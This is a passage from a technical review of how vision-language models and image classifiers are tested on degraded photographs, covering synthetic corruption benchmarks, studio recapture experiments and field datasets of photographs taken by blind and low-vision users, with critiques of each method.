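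The labels "low" and "high" have no common scale across alterations. Low rotation is 5 degrees and low JPEG compression is a quality setting of 80, and nobody can say whether these are equally mild without asking people what they can still make out. The levels of glass blur may be labelled in the wrong order, because they differ in the width of the smoothing, and wider smoothing could hide some of the disorder that the glass effect creates.

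The 34-point drop also needs careful interpretation. Enlarging a picture sixfold removes no information by itself. Saxena and colleagues attribute the drop to artefacts of interpolation, the process that fills in the new pixels. Cropping out part of the scene would also explain a drop of this size, and would make some of the questions unanswerable.

Some of the on-off edits can change the right answer. Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting the colours by 10.1, and mirroring by 6.9. Inversion makes a red car cyan, and mirroring moves a cup from the left to the right, but the answer key stays the same, so a model that correctly describes the edited picture is marked wrong on questions about colour or position.

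An ImageNet-C-style corruption error, which divides a model's error rate on corrupted images by a baseline model's, does not settle which model is most robust either. With Gemma 3 as the baseline instead of AlexNet, Qwen3-VL-30B has the best score on MMBench, 62.9%. But Qwen gets 9.3% of clean questions wrong and Gemma 14.7%, a ratio of 63%, so the score reflects almost nothing beyond Qwen's higher accuracy on undamaged pictures.

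Developers can also train on public formulas, and a model trained on the test corruptions will look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged this and supplied four extra corruptions for tuning. Saxena and colleagues recommend that developers train with more resampling, warping and flips. That may well improve the models, but scores on those same alterations would then be a weaker guide to how the models handle damage absent from their training.

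### R-Bench and the route from scene to model

VLM-RobustBench treats its alterations as a list, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *R-Bench*, assign 33 types of damage to seven steps in an image's path from the scene to the model. They insist that damage at the first two steps requires a real change to the surroundings or the camera, and they create only the remaining types by editing image files.

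| Step | Examples of damage | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Dim light, strong light, something in the way | New photograph |
| Camera | Lens blur, shaking, an obstacle on the lens | New photograph |
| Conversion to digital values | Several kinds of noise | Edit |
| Compression | JPEG and similar formats | Edit |
| Transmission | Blocks lost, repeated or swapped | Edit |
| Decoding | Wrong brightness or saturation | Edit |
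| Enhancement | Too much smoothing, changed sharpness | Edit |

This order makes it easier to judge which edits to trust. Compression and lost blocks happen to files in real life, so computing them comes close to reproducing the actual event. Noise arises in the sensor, so adding it to a finished file only imitates it. Later benchmarks have not always made this distinction. *CLEAR* (2026) sorts 16 corruptions by their real-world source, including a "capture" group with lens flare, motion blur and a dirty lens, but applies them to pictures from six existing question sets.

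R-Bench contains 1,485 questions, each with an original picture and a damaged one. A third are multiple choice, a third need a short answer and a third ask for a caption. R-Bench defines its three levels of damage by human perception, unlike the settings in VLM-RobustBench. At the lowest level, viewers can just notice the difference. At the middle level, the damage is obvious but viewers still understand the picture. At the highest level, the damage misleads viewers, for instance about how many people are present. Many questions about pictures at the highest level therefore cannot be answered, and failures on them are weak evidence against a model's robustness.

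Li and colleagues report two scores. "Absolute robustness" is the score on damaged pictures. "Relative robustness" multiplies the score on the original by the agreement between the model's two answers:

R_r = Score(truth, answer to original) × Score(answer to original, answer to damaged)

For multiple-choice questions, this is the share that the model answers correctly both times. Giving the same wrong answer twice scores zero, so a model with low initial accuracy gets no credit for a small drop in accuracy.

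Of the 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier, GPT-4o was the most robust in absolute terms. Its multiple-choice accuracy was 82% with slight image damage, 77% with moderate damage and 74% with severe damage. People did much better, though the human baseline came from only five participants, with the best and worst excluded. Damage from the surroundings and the camera severely reduced every model's performance, which is a good reason to distrust a test that uses only file edits.

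It is harder to say how much worse these two steps are, because each type of damage has only 45 damaged pictures on average, spread over three strengths and three tasks. The originals also come partly from existing datasets and partly from robots that the team drove through rooms and streets. The team could not photograph the old dataset scenes again in dimmer light, so the new photographs presumably show different scenes from many of the edited ones.

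### RealityBench: a simulated phone on a roof

A renderer can calculate glare, focus and blur from the scene itself, before any tones clip. RealityBench does this in the 3D program Blender for eleven kinds of scene, seven from rooftop solar installation and four from vehicle repair. Perrault and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could help workers document a job, so each of the 1,378 frames comes with a request for a particular photograph and a question about its content. The model has to judge whether the frame is adequate and then answer the question, for example by reading a serial number or saying whether a bolt is present.

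The simulated phones have main lenses equivalent to 24–28 mm, sensors 5.6 to 9.8 mm wide and apertures from f/1.6 to f/2.4. Some also have wide-angle and telephoto lenses. In 70% of frames the phone is steady and in focus. In 15% the autofocus has locked onto something else, and in another 15% the hand shakes during an exposure of 1/500 to 1/25 of a second. Software then adds sensor noise, white balance, tone mapping, darker corners, colour fringes and JPEG compression.

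The program picks the shutter time for shaken frames at random instead of calculating it from the light in the scene, which is a gap in an otherwise careful chain. By the usual exposure rule for full sun, a phone at f/1.8 and ISO 50 would use about 1/4000 of a second, short enough to avoid blur from almost any hand shake. Exposures of 1/25 of a second are more likely in the shade under a solar panel. The mix of faults is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating how often each fault occurs on a real roof.

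The program has the position of every object, so it can also check the quality of the photograph. A number plate must have at least 12 pixels per character, be turned no more than 45 degrees from head-on, and have no more than 30% of its area washed out. Other scenes have similar rules, including some about composition. Perrault and colleagues tuned the rules on ratings by six people, four of them authors, and then tested them on 95 new frames. The rules matched the majority rating on 82% of these frames, about as often as one rater agrees with the others. They tended to be too strict, rejecting 13 of the 33 frames that most raters accepted.

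The rules separate readable from unreadable pictures. On questions that involve reading, models scored 0.58 to 0.70 higher (out of 1) on accepted frames than on rejected ones. The instructions required models to give their best reading even from a bad photograph, so they could not lose points for guessing. A model could also warn the user by marking the photograph inadequate.

On the accepted frames, the 26 models scored between 0.62 and 0.84 for their answers, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at the top and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra just behind. Averages for eight of the ten reading tasks were 0.90 or higher. Physical details were much harder:

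- Models judged whether a wire touched the roof with an average score of 0.57.
- They recognised whether a bolt was present with an average score of 0.67.
- They read a tape measure to within an eighth of an inch only 11% of the time, and the best models managed 36%.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest at judging whether a photograph was adequate, with an F1 score of 0.61. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted photographs that were adequate, with recall, the share of adequate photographs that were accepted. A single human rater who had not helped design the rules scored 0.59, so the leading models perform about as well as one person on a task where people often disagree.

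Perrault and colleagues also asked three kinds of question about real photographs: reading a tape measure, naming the visible side of a car and rating the severity of damage. Models that did well on the renders tended to do well on the photographs, with rank correlations from 0.63 to 0.79. This supports the choice of tasks but does not validate the simulated lens, shake or noise, because the models could rank the same even if every rendered frame were too sharp or too noisy. The real tape measures were also held against monitors, tables and fences, not solar panels.

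### DarkQA: scanned rooms with the light turned down

DarkQA combines both methods. Park and colleagues rendered 3,911 views from scans of 52 indoor scenes, mostly rooms in homes, then darkened them at five levels (2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9 stops) with the light formula given above. They generated about 9,400 multiple-choice questions by applying rules to the scans' object labels and depth measurements. Examples include what room is shown, what colour an object is and which object is closest. Random guessing would get 33% right.

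Software makes the noisy version of each dark view by estimating the raw sensor data and adding shot noise, electronic noise, faint horizontal bands and rounding errors. A real camera could not supply the noise-free version for comparison.

However, the method dims every part of a room by the same factor, and the shadows stay where they were when the room was scanned because the scans preserve the original lighting. In a real room at night, the television may be bright while a corner is black, and a single warm lamp changes the colours.

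Of the simulations described here, DarkQA has the most direct check of its image quality. Park and colleagues used pairs of real photographs, one in normal light and one in low light, and artificially darkened the normal one to compare it with the real dark one. Their method reproduced the real noise far more closely than simple darkening did, reducing a measure of the difference between the two noise distributions from 14.8 to 3.3. Overall similarity improved only slightly, from 0.757 to 0.785, where 1 means identical. The photographs came from an Intel RealSense, a depth camera common on robots, so the check provides little evidence about phones, which remove noise and merge frames. It also compared only the images, not models' answers about them.

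All the VLMs became less accurate as the light fell, and many were close to chance at the two darkest levels. At nine stops, some did worse than GPT-4 given only the question text. GPT-4o, the best of the VLMs, is now an old model. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, a small open model, missed 89% of the objects that were present but rarely reported ones that were absent. It also answered "black" to 88% of colour questions, although black was correct for only 15%. Brightening the pictures with software improved accuracy at the two darkest levels but reduced it at the first three.

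On a separate set of open-ended questions about similar rooms, GPT-4o's score fell from 75.0% in normal light to 72.4% when the images were four stops darker and 66.8% at 7.5 stops. People's scores fell from 85.1% to 74.2% and then 50.7%. GPT-4o outscored people at 7.5 stops, probably because it could use faint differences between pixels that people miss. From that level on, many of the pictures are too dark for people to answer the questions, so the steepest part of DarkQA's decline mostly reflects how much information remains in the file. The first two levels are a better test of robustness.

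## Studio tests with a real camera

In a studio test, the tester photographs a target with a real camera in a room where they control the lighting and the position of everything. The shutter, focus, sensor noise and camera software affect the picture as they would in ordinary use, and the tester can recreate the same conditions later. The main drawback is the work of obtaining, placing and lighting every object. The best-known studio benchmarks reduce this work by photographing pictures of objects instead, but an attempt to repeat one of them in a different studio suggests that such shortcuts can change which method performs best.

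### Building a studio

The room has to be dark so that the tester's lamps are the only source of light. The camera stands on a tripod or another fixed mount, and a computer triggers it so that nobody nudges it between shots. The target goes in a marked place. With everything still, the computer runs through a grid of camera settings under one lamp arrangement, then changes the lamps and repeats the grid. It logs the settings for each file.

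Testers need to control viewpoint with the same precision. Marks on the floor or table are enough for a few camera positions, while a robot arm can return to dozens of programmed heights and tilts. A turntable is a cheap way to turn a medicine box by exactly 10 degrees, but it also changes the angle at which light hits the label. To change only the viewpoint, the tester has to keep the box and lamps still and move the camera.

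Five camera positions, six lamp arrangements and 27 exposure settings make 810 photographs of one box. A tester who only wants to know how a phone app performs can skip the manual settings, which few users change, and take three auto-exposure shots for each combination of camera position and lamp arrangement, or 90 in all. The manual settings help explain failures. If the model misreads the label under auto exposure but reads it reliably at another setting, the room had enough light and the exposure was at fault.

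### ImageNet-ES: photographs of a screen

For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek, Park and colleagues built a studio of this kind to test image classifiers. They put a large television, two ceiling lamps and a computer-controlled camera in a dark room. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 categories on the screen and photographed each one with the lamps on and off. The dataset, ImageNet-ES (for "environment" and "sensor"), has 202,000 images. It contains five auto-exposure shots and 27 manual ones for each of the 1,000 test pictures under each lamp setting. The manual shots cover every combination of three ISO values, three shutter times and three apertures.

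The choice of exposure greatly affected recognition. EfficientNet-B0, a small classifier, recognised 88.1% of the original pictures, 51.4% of the auto-exposure shots and 83.8% of the shots at the best manual setting. For eight of the 11 models, auto exposure did worse than the average over all 27 manual settings, even though some of those settings ruined the picture.

Baek and colleagues conclude that auto exposure suits human taste but not models. They may be right, but a bright screen in a dark room is also hard for a light meter to handle. A camera that gives weight to the dark surroundings will overexpose the screen, which could explain some of the gap.

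Switching the lamps on or off changed the compared models' accuracy on auto-exposure photos by only 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points. This is a weak test of lighting because the television emits its own light, whereas a cardboard medicine box would not be visible with the lamps off.

Photographing a printed or displayed picture in place of the object it shows is called recapture. It gives testers a thousand targets with known answers for the price of a screen or a printer, but it has side effects:

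- **The old light stays in the picture.** If the original photograph has glare across the "5 mg", the glare remains there wherever the studio lamp stands. A new lamp brightens a flat sheet and cannot cast the object's shadow.
- **The picture has no depth.** Moving the camera sideways skews the sheet but never reveals the side of the box.
- **The medium adds its own faults.** A screen has a pixel grid and a print has ink dots, and either can lose detail or contrast before the camera records anything.
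- **The surroundings affect the exposure.** The camera may set its exposure for the page or wall around the picture, even if the tester later crops them out.

Baek and colleagues acknowledge that displays may not reproduce how light interacts with solid objects, and they suggest using printed photographs or real objects instead.

### Printed pictures and the Lens method

*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* followed the suggestion to use prints. For ImageNet-ES-Diverse, the team printed 1,000 pictures on separate A4 sheets of PVC and fixed each one to a board with magnets, 28 cm from the camera. Two lamps, one on each side, gave six lighting conditions. The team took 27 manual and five automatic shots of each picture under each condition, for a total of 192,000 images (1,000 × 6 × 32). The medium also affected which exposures worked. In one comparison of the same picture under the same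 lamp setting, fast shutter speeds gave good images of the screen but poor images of the print.

The same paper introduced Lens, a method for choosing the exposure. The camera photographs the scene at several settings, the classifier processes every photograph, and Lens keeps the one with the highest confidence:

p* = the setting p that maximises Q(x_p), where Q(x) = max over c of P(c | x)

Here x_p is the photograph taken at setting p, and P(c | x) is the probability the classifier gives to category c for photograph x. Suppose the classifier gives "dog" 45% on the auto-exposure shot and 92% on a darker one. Lens keeps the darker shot and answers "dog". If a third, nearly black shot yields "bear" at 97%, Lens keeps that one and wrongly answers "bear". The method needs no training or correct answers, but it relies on confidence being a good sign of correctness.

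On the prints, average accuracy over the 12 model configurations was 34.2% with auto exposure and 59.8% with Lens. On the screen, it was 59.8% with auto exposure and 85.6% with Lens. A single fixed manual setting, chosen afterwards for its accuracy across both datasets, reached 58.3% on the prints. Nearly all of Lens's gain on the prints could therefore be achieved without adapting to each scene, which suggests that something was wrong with the auto-exposure shots.

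The reported capture time is also optimistic. The paper gives 2.41 seconds for all 27 settings and 0.16 seconds for the 18 fastest. Both figures are sums of the shutter times (for the 18 fastest, 9 × (1/60 + 1/1000) ≈ 0.16), so they leave out any delay between shots.

In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and supplies the visual encoder for many VLMs. They found that confidence can be a poor guide, because many of Lens's wrong choices were photographs that the model represented very differently from ordinary pictures. Their method selects the five exposures that the model represents most like ordinary pictures, makes cropped and flipped versions, and takes a vote among the most confident of these. On the prints, it scored 67.3%, against 61.1% for CLIP with Lens and 37.7% with auto exposure. Voting seems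 to matter more than selecting exposures, since a vote over all 27 gave 66.4%.

Im and colleagues also tried an easier substitute, digitally changing the brightness and colour of the auto-exposure shots. This changed accuracy on the prints by less than one point across seven existing methods for adapting a model during use. The result confirms that editing cannot replace a second exposure in a real studio.

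### Twenty pictures, printed again

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, tested whether Lens would keep its lead in a different studio. They chose 20 of the 1,000 pictures at random, printed them on vinyl and photographed them with a Sony camera on a tripod. One lamp in front of the print provided five levels of light. At each level, they took three auto-exposure shots and also took photos with the same 27 manual settings as the original benchmark.

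They repeated this in four set-ups that differed only in print size and zoom. Set-up A was their best reconstruction of the original procedure, based on its published description and the sizes of the released images. It printed each image pixel as one dot at 600 dots per inch, so a 500-pixel-wide picture came out 21 mm wide in the middle of a white page. Set-up B zoomed in on the same small print. Set-up C enlarged the print to 130 mm, and set-up D combined the large print with a closer zoom.

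The table gives average accuracy over 12 configurations of image classifiers. The share of the frame is calculated from the crop sizes for one typical picture.

| Set-up | Print width | Share of frame | Auto exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark, same 20 pictures | – | 0.2% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% |
| A: small print | 21 mm | 0.3% | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% |
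| B: small print, zoomed | 21 mm | 1.9% | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% |
| C: large print | 130 mm | 10% | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% |
| D: large print, zoomed | 130 mm | 70% | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% |

With the same pictures, lamp levels and classifiers, enlarging the print raised accuracy under auto-exposure by 32 points. Zooming in on the small print added only 7 points, even though the camera then recorded about 840 pixels across a picture that originally had 500. Printing the pictures small had probably already removed much of the detail, and zooming could not recover it. Someone who saw only the 54% from set-up A might easily have blamed the lighting.

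Lens also lost its lead over auto exposure. It won for all 12 configurations on the released benchmark, but trailed by 0.6 to 1.6 points on average in the new set-ups. With 20 pictures, that gap is far too small to show that auto exposure is better. With the large prints, Lens was still ahead by 2 to 9 points for some of the weaker classifiers (the three ResNet configurations and EfficientNet-B0).

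Lens and the best fixed setting each scored only 3 or 4 points higher in set-up A than on the released benchmark, whereas auto exposure scored 25 points higher. Lens's lead on the benchmark therefore seems to come more from unusually poor auto-exposure shots than from choosing by confidence.

### Why the results differ

Yuan and colleagues propose four explanations for the discrepancy and are careful to say that their experiments cannot decide between them.

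**Print and image quality.** The released images look blurrier than the new ones, possibly because of the printing, focus or cropping. Such blur should lower accuracy at every exposure, but the best manual setting did almost as well on the released images as in set-up A. Blur is therefore unlikely to explain most of the auto-exposure gap, though it could also have affected the confidence scores that Lens uses.

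**Metering area.** In the released auto-exposure shots, the print often looks dark. A simple light meter sets the exposure so that the area it measures comes out mid-grey, like a surface that reflects about 18% of the light. If most of that area is white page reflecting 80%, everything comes out 80/18 ≈ 4.4 times too dark, or about two stops. This fits the dark prints well, but auto exposure worked in set-up A, where the print was just as small and also lay on a white page. The explanation therefore also requires some other difference between the set-ups, perhaps in how the two cameras weight the parts of the frame. Settling this would require the uncropped originals and their exposure data.

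The original studio had two lamps near the target, and the new one had a single lamp in front. Yuan and colleagues see no clear evidence that the original lighting was much harder. Both studies report lamp settings (up to 255 in one, up to 100% in the other) rather than lux, so readers can't compare the light levels directly.

The original team used a Canon camera, and another maker's camera may differ in metering, automatic ISO, tone curves and JPEG processing. Photographing the same prints under the same lamps with both cameras would test this directly.

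### Four real objects

To avoid printing, Yuan and colleagues also photographed scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog against black cloth. They used 288 manual settings and three lighting conditions: dim reflected light, light from the front and light from behind. The classifier's answer counted as correct if it was any of ImageNet's 118 dog categories for the dog, 12 car categories for the cars or three frog categories for the frog. Auto exposure scored 62.5% and Lens 51.4%. Auto exposure scored higher in eight of the 12 combinations of model and lighting, Lens scored higher in two, and they tied in the other two.

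Four objects under three lights give only 12 cases per configuration, so a single case changes accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. Across all configurations, the totals are 90 and 74 correct answers out of 144, and these answers are not independent because every classifier received photographs of the same four objects. Lens also chose from 288 photographs instead of 27, which gave it many more chances to select a confident mistake. The pilot is good evidence that Lens's large lead does not automatically carry over to real objects, but weak evidence that auto exposure is generally better.

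The study also reports an "oracle" that picks the best exposure for each object and model after the fact. It scored 97.9%, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that better exposure control could still help a lot. The score is weak evidence for this, because the oracle succeeds if any one of the 288 photographs gets a correct answer. A classifier that guessed independently and at random among 1,000 categories would almost certainly pass on the dog, and would have a 97% chance of passing on each car and a 58% chance on the frog. That averages about 88% without using the images. Luck plays a smaller part with real classifiers, which give similar answers to similar exposures, but the oracle is still an unrealistic target. With 27 exposures and 200 categories, as in the printed tests, random guessing would reach only 13%, so the oracle's 79% in set-up A is better evidence of room for improvement.

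Im and colleagues also used the released images, so their lead of about 30 points over auto exposure may partly reflect the same poor shots. Their smaller lead over Lens does not depend on auto exposure. All these studio results, including those for CLIP, come from tasks in which the model chooses a category. A VLM that has to read "5 mg" from a box might respond quite differently to print size or exposure.

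### What a studio protocol has to fix and report

Most of the entries below come from the recapture problems and the differences between the two studios. The last column gives an example for a medicine box photographed with a phone.

| Item | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Screens, prints and solid objects respond differently to light | Real box, glossy card |
| Print scale | A larger print raised accuracy by 32 points | Not a recapture; letters 2 mm high |
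| Share of frame | It affects both the detail recorded and the exposure | Front of box 120 × 60 mm, 6% of the frame |
| Metering area | A white page or black cloth can mislead the meter | Whole frame, no tap on the screen |
| Focus | The camera may focus on another surface | Autofocus, sharpness checked in every file |
| Camera lens | It sets the field of view and distortion | Main lens, 26 mm equivalent, 30 cm from the label |
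| Lamp position | It determines where glare and shadows fall | 50 cm away, 45° to the left, 30° above |
| Measured light | "50% brightness" differs between lamps | 20 lux at the label, 2,700 K |
| File processing | Software can remove or alter detail | Night mode on; app shrinks the JPEG to 1,500 pixels wide |
| Cropping | It removes context and changes the size of the print in the image | None |

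Testers should keep these items constant unless they are deliberately varying one of them. Even a recorded distance can be ambiguous. Yuan and colleagues report 21 cm between camera and target, but their crop sizes imply that the frame covered about 30 cm from top to bottom. A 28 mm lens on a full-frame camera would have to be roughly 37 cm from the target to cover that height, measured from its optical centre. The 21 cm was presumably measured from the front of the lens barrel, so another team that measured 21 cm from the sensor would get a different picture.

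File processing is easy to overlook because its effects may be invisible. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 visual encoders and found that simple classifiers could often identify an image's JPEG quality, sharpening or resizing from the encoder's output alone. CLIP-type encoders carried the strongest traces. Of the ten images that one CLIP encoder ranked most similar to a given photograph, 70% came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 53% for an encoder trained only to classify. These traces can affect what a model recognises. If a tester takes all the bright photographs with a new phone and all the dark ones with an old camera, the model may respond to the camera as well as the light.

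Ramos and colleagues also photographed each of 730 objects or scenes from the same angle with a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, using automatic exposure and white balance and no flash. A studio can use this design to compare cameras on the same scene.

Where the camera allows it, testers should also save the raw sensor data. *Allegory of the Cave* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLM trained on images derived from raw files, with an emphasis on dim and high-contrast scenes. It answered 82.7% of 2,183 test questions correctly, as graded by a language model. The same base model scored 78.8% after training on ordinary versions of the same images. Raw data may not explain the whole difference, because the raw-data model also received the ISO, exposure time and aperture. But in one example, ordinary processing clipped 5.8% of the pixels, and the lost information was concentrated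 in the illuminated text needed for the answer. With a raw file, a tester can check whether the sensor recorded the text and later processing removed it.

### Standards for measuring the camera

Established standards can describe the camera itself. IS&T's *Camera Measurement Standards*, a summary by the Society for Imaging Science and Technology, lists thirteen documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These are the most useful for a studio test:

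| Property of the camera | Standard |
|---|---|
| Fine detail it can record | ISO 12233 |
| Noise and range from dark to bright | ISO 15739 |
| Relation between light and file values | ISO 14524 |
| Uneven brightness or colour across the frame | ISO 17957 |
| Bending of straight lines | ISO 17850 |
| Stray light that lowers contrast | ISO 18844 |
| Performance in low light | ISO 19093 |
| Optical stabilisation against hand shake | ISO 20954-1 |
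| Colour | ISO 17321-1 |

Testers should check for the latest edition of a standard. ISO's *Digital cameras — Resolution and spatial frequency responses* (2024), for example, is the fifth edition of ISO 12233. IEEE (2024), an engineering association, has a separate standard for car cameras, IEEE 2020, which includes objective tests of image quality.

These standards help another laboratory judge whether its camera is similar enough for a fair comparison, or find out why the results differ, but they don't measure whether a VLM gives the right answer. ISO 19093, for instance, reports texture as well as noise. A phone that blurs small print while removing noise would look good if only noise were measured.

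ISO's *Photography — Guidelines for reliable testing of digital still cameras* (2016) rejects product comparisons made under conditions that nobody can replicate. For visual judgements, it recommends at least five viewers with tested eyesight and a calibrated display. If there are fewer than 20 viewers, each should preferably judge every image twice, in a new random order, with a break after 15 to 25 images. ISO wrote these rules for rating image quality, but they would also suit a panel deciding which photographs of a medicine label are legible.

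## Field tests with photographs people take themselves

In a studio test, the tester chooses each photograph's faults and the question that goes with it. A field test uses photographs that a system's users take in the places where they use it. These photographs show which faults occur in practice, how often and in what combinations, so they can supply the realistic mix of conditions that R depends on. They also show what users want to know.

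The questions users ask matter as much as the faults in their photographs. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app first described each photograph, and these descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. Users then asked follow-up questions in 68% of the 551 diary entries. The wrong answers mentioned earlier came from these follow-ups, and 34.6% of the answers to questions about text or graphics contained at least one false detail. A test of descriptions alone would have missed most of these errors.

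The participants knew that researchers were recording them, and all were experienced users of such apps. One person contributed 62 entries and another only five, so the error rates partly reflect the habits of a few people.

### Free capture: VizWiz

In free capture, people photograph whatever they like for their own reasons. The best-known collection comes from the VizWiz phone app, whose users took a picture and recorded a spoken question about it. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents 31,173 of these questions with their pictures and ten new answers to each, written by paid online workers.

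The workers could also reply "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor, or "unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer. About 28% of the questions could not be answered for one of these reasons. For the 2020 version of the dataset, *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026) gives 27% in the training set and 32% in the validation set. A studio test cannot measure this rate, because the tester chooses how bad the photographs are. The two replies also call for different remedies, since someone whose medicine label is blurred needs to hold the phone still and someone who has photographed the back of the box needs to turn the box over.

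When people take their own photographs, testers know little about the conditions. If a model reads one person's label and misreads another's, the cause could be the box, the lighting, the phone or the way the person took the picture. Gurari and colleagues also stripped the metadata from every picture to protect users' privacy, which would have removed any record of shutter time and ISO along with the location.

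### Instructed capture: ObjectNet

Testers gain some control by telling people what to photograph and how. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had 5,982 online workers photograph household objects in their own homes. The instructions assigned each photograph one of four rooms, one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 object rotations. An animated block on the phone's screen showed how to turn the object and then stayed over the camera image as a guide. Even so, workers matched the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees.

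The 95,824 photographs would have cost about $24,000 in wages, at the estimated 1.5 minutes per photograph and $10 an hour. Barbu and colleagues discarded nearly half of them. In 23% of cases, the worker had no suitable object and photographed a picture of one on a screen. Another 20% came from shared workplaces where many workers used the same backgrounds. The final set has 50,000 photographs of 313 types of object.

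Six image classifiers from 2012 to 2018 performed 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the unusual rooms, angles and rotations, which probably explain much of it. But the photographs also came from different cameras and homes, and ImageNet mostly contains pictures that people had chosen to share online. Comparisons between conditions within ObjectNet are safer, because the instructions randomly assigned the room, angle and rotation for each photograph, though not the lighting.

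The same approach would also work for the medicine label. A tester could ask 50 people to photograph their own medicine boxes beside the bed with only the lamp on, once from above and once at an angle. The lamps and boxes would vary as they do in real homes, but the tester would know which condition each photograph was meant to show.

### Garg and colleagues' product photographs

Garg and colleagues ran the most careful field test of VLMs on this kind of task. They first surveyed blind and low-vision people to find out what a useful answer has to contain. About two thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part, and 63% of all participants usually needed two or three attempts. The error participants met most often was an accurate description that left out something critical, such as the brand or the ingredients. One participant, whose husband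 is very allergic to peaches, had a tool identify canned pears as peaches. About 45% said they would mostly or almost always use AI alone to read a medicine label, although several tools warn against it.

Garg and colleagues started with 23,431 VizWiz photographs. Five online workers had already tried to caption each one and had marked its faults. The study kept the 14,398 photographs that contained text and that at least three workers had managed to caption. A photograph counted as clear if at least four workers saw no fault, and as faulty if at least four agreed on a fault. The study left out 6,367 photographs on which the workers were more divided, so it provides little evidence about photographs of intermediate quality.

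Four researchers then picked out the photographs that showed a single packaged product and labelled each with the product (soup), the brand (Campbell's) and the variety (tomato, low sodium). A second researcher checked every label. The work took more than three months and produced 729 clear and 1,130 faulty photographs.

Four VLMs described every photograph in response to the same prompt, and the researchers marked all 7,436 descriptions by hand, without knowing which model had written each one or which faults the workers had reported. They accepted small spelling mistakes and synonyms such as "soda" for "soft drink", but not "grilled chicken" for fried chicken. On a trial sample of 200 descriptions, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.859, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They chose to mark by hand partly because another AI model might accept "Diet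 Coke" for "Coke Zero".

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that were correct:

| Faults in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Any | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
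| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 18.7 |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| All three | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |

The marking was strict, so not every error was a false statement. Llama described a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends as lemon-flavoured Lemon Head candy, which counted as wrong because it left out the word "chewy" and part of the brand. Other errors were inventions, such as Gemini's description of a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup.

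In the table's first two rows, Molmo was right about five more of the clear photographs than Llama, but Llama was right about 90 more of the faulty ones. Most of Llama's advantage comes from rotation, since 76 of those 90 are among the 408 photographs in the four rows with rotation. Molmo was slightly ahead on photographs that were only blurred. A user who holds products upright but has shaky hands would see little difference between the models, while one who often photographs boxes sideways would do much better with Llama.

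GPT-4.1's lead over Gemini also depends on the mix of photographs. GPT-4.1 did better on faulty photographs overall, but Gemini gave more correct descriptions of those with both blur and rotation (50, compared with 43 for GPT-4.1).

The version of GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash from the same year, and Llama 3.2 and this version of Molmo from September 2024. Garg and colleagues also ran Llama and Molmo in a compressed form to fit their hardware, which may have reduced the models' accuracy. No results for newer models on these photographs appear to have been published. Rotation, at least, seems easy to fix, since software can turn a picture upright before the model receives it.

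### When faults occur together

Almost 60% of the faulty photographs had more than one fault. GPT-4.1 described 82.8% of products correctly when the photograph had one fault and 69.4% when it had several. Molmo's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 27.8%.

Garg and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each fault changes the odds (the ratio of right to wrong) of a correct description. Blur reduced the odds by 88.3%, bad framing by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%. Accuracy falls by a smaller percentage than the odds do. When GPT-4.1 describes a clear photograph of a product with a flat label and little text, the fitted odds are about 38 to 1. Blur reduces them to about 4.5 to 1, so accuracy falls from 97% to 82%.

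If the effects of blur and framing multiplied, the odds for a photograph with both faults would be about 0.7 to 1, or 41% accuracy, but the fitted value is 70%. Garg and colleagues suggest that once a photograph is bad enough, further damage makes little difference. The way they selected photographs could also explain the gap. A photograph with several severe faults would rarely have received three captions, so those that remained may have had milder faults or an unusually large logo. In that case, the study underestimates how much faults compound in everyday use.

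A rounded label, as on a can, had no significant effect by itself, but a large panel of text reduced the odds of a correct description by 43.5%. These results are for naming a product, and reading small print is harder. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two reading aids correctly identified all the words in flat printed material but only 13% of those on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Garg and colleagues' results do not cover expiry dates or ingredient lists, which they could not label reliably.

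### What human readers can establish

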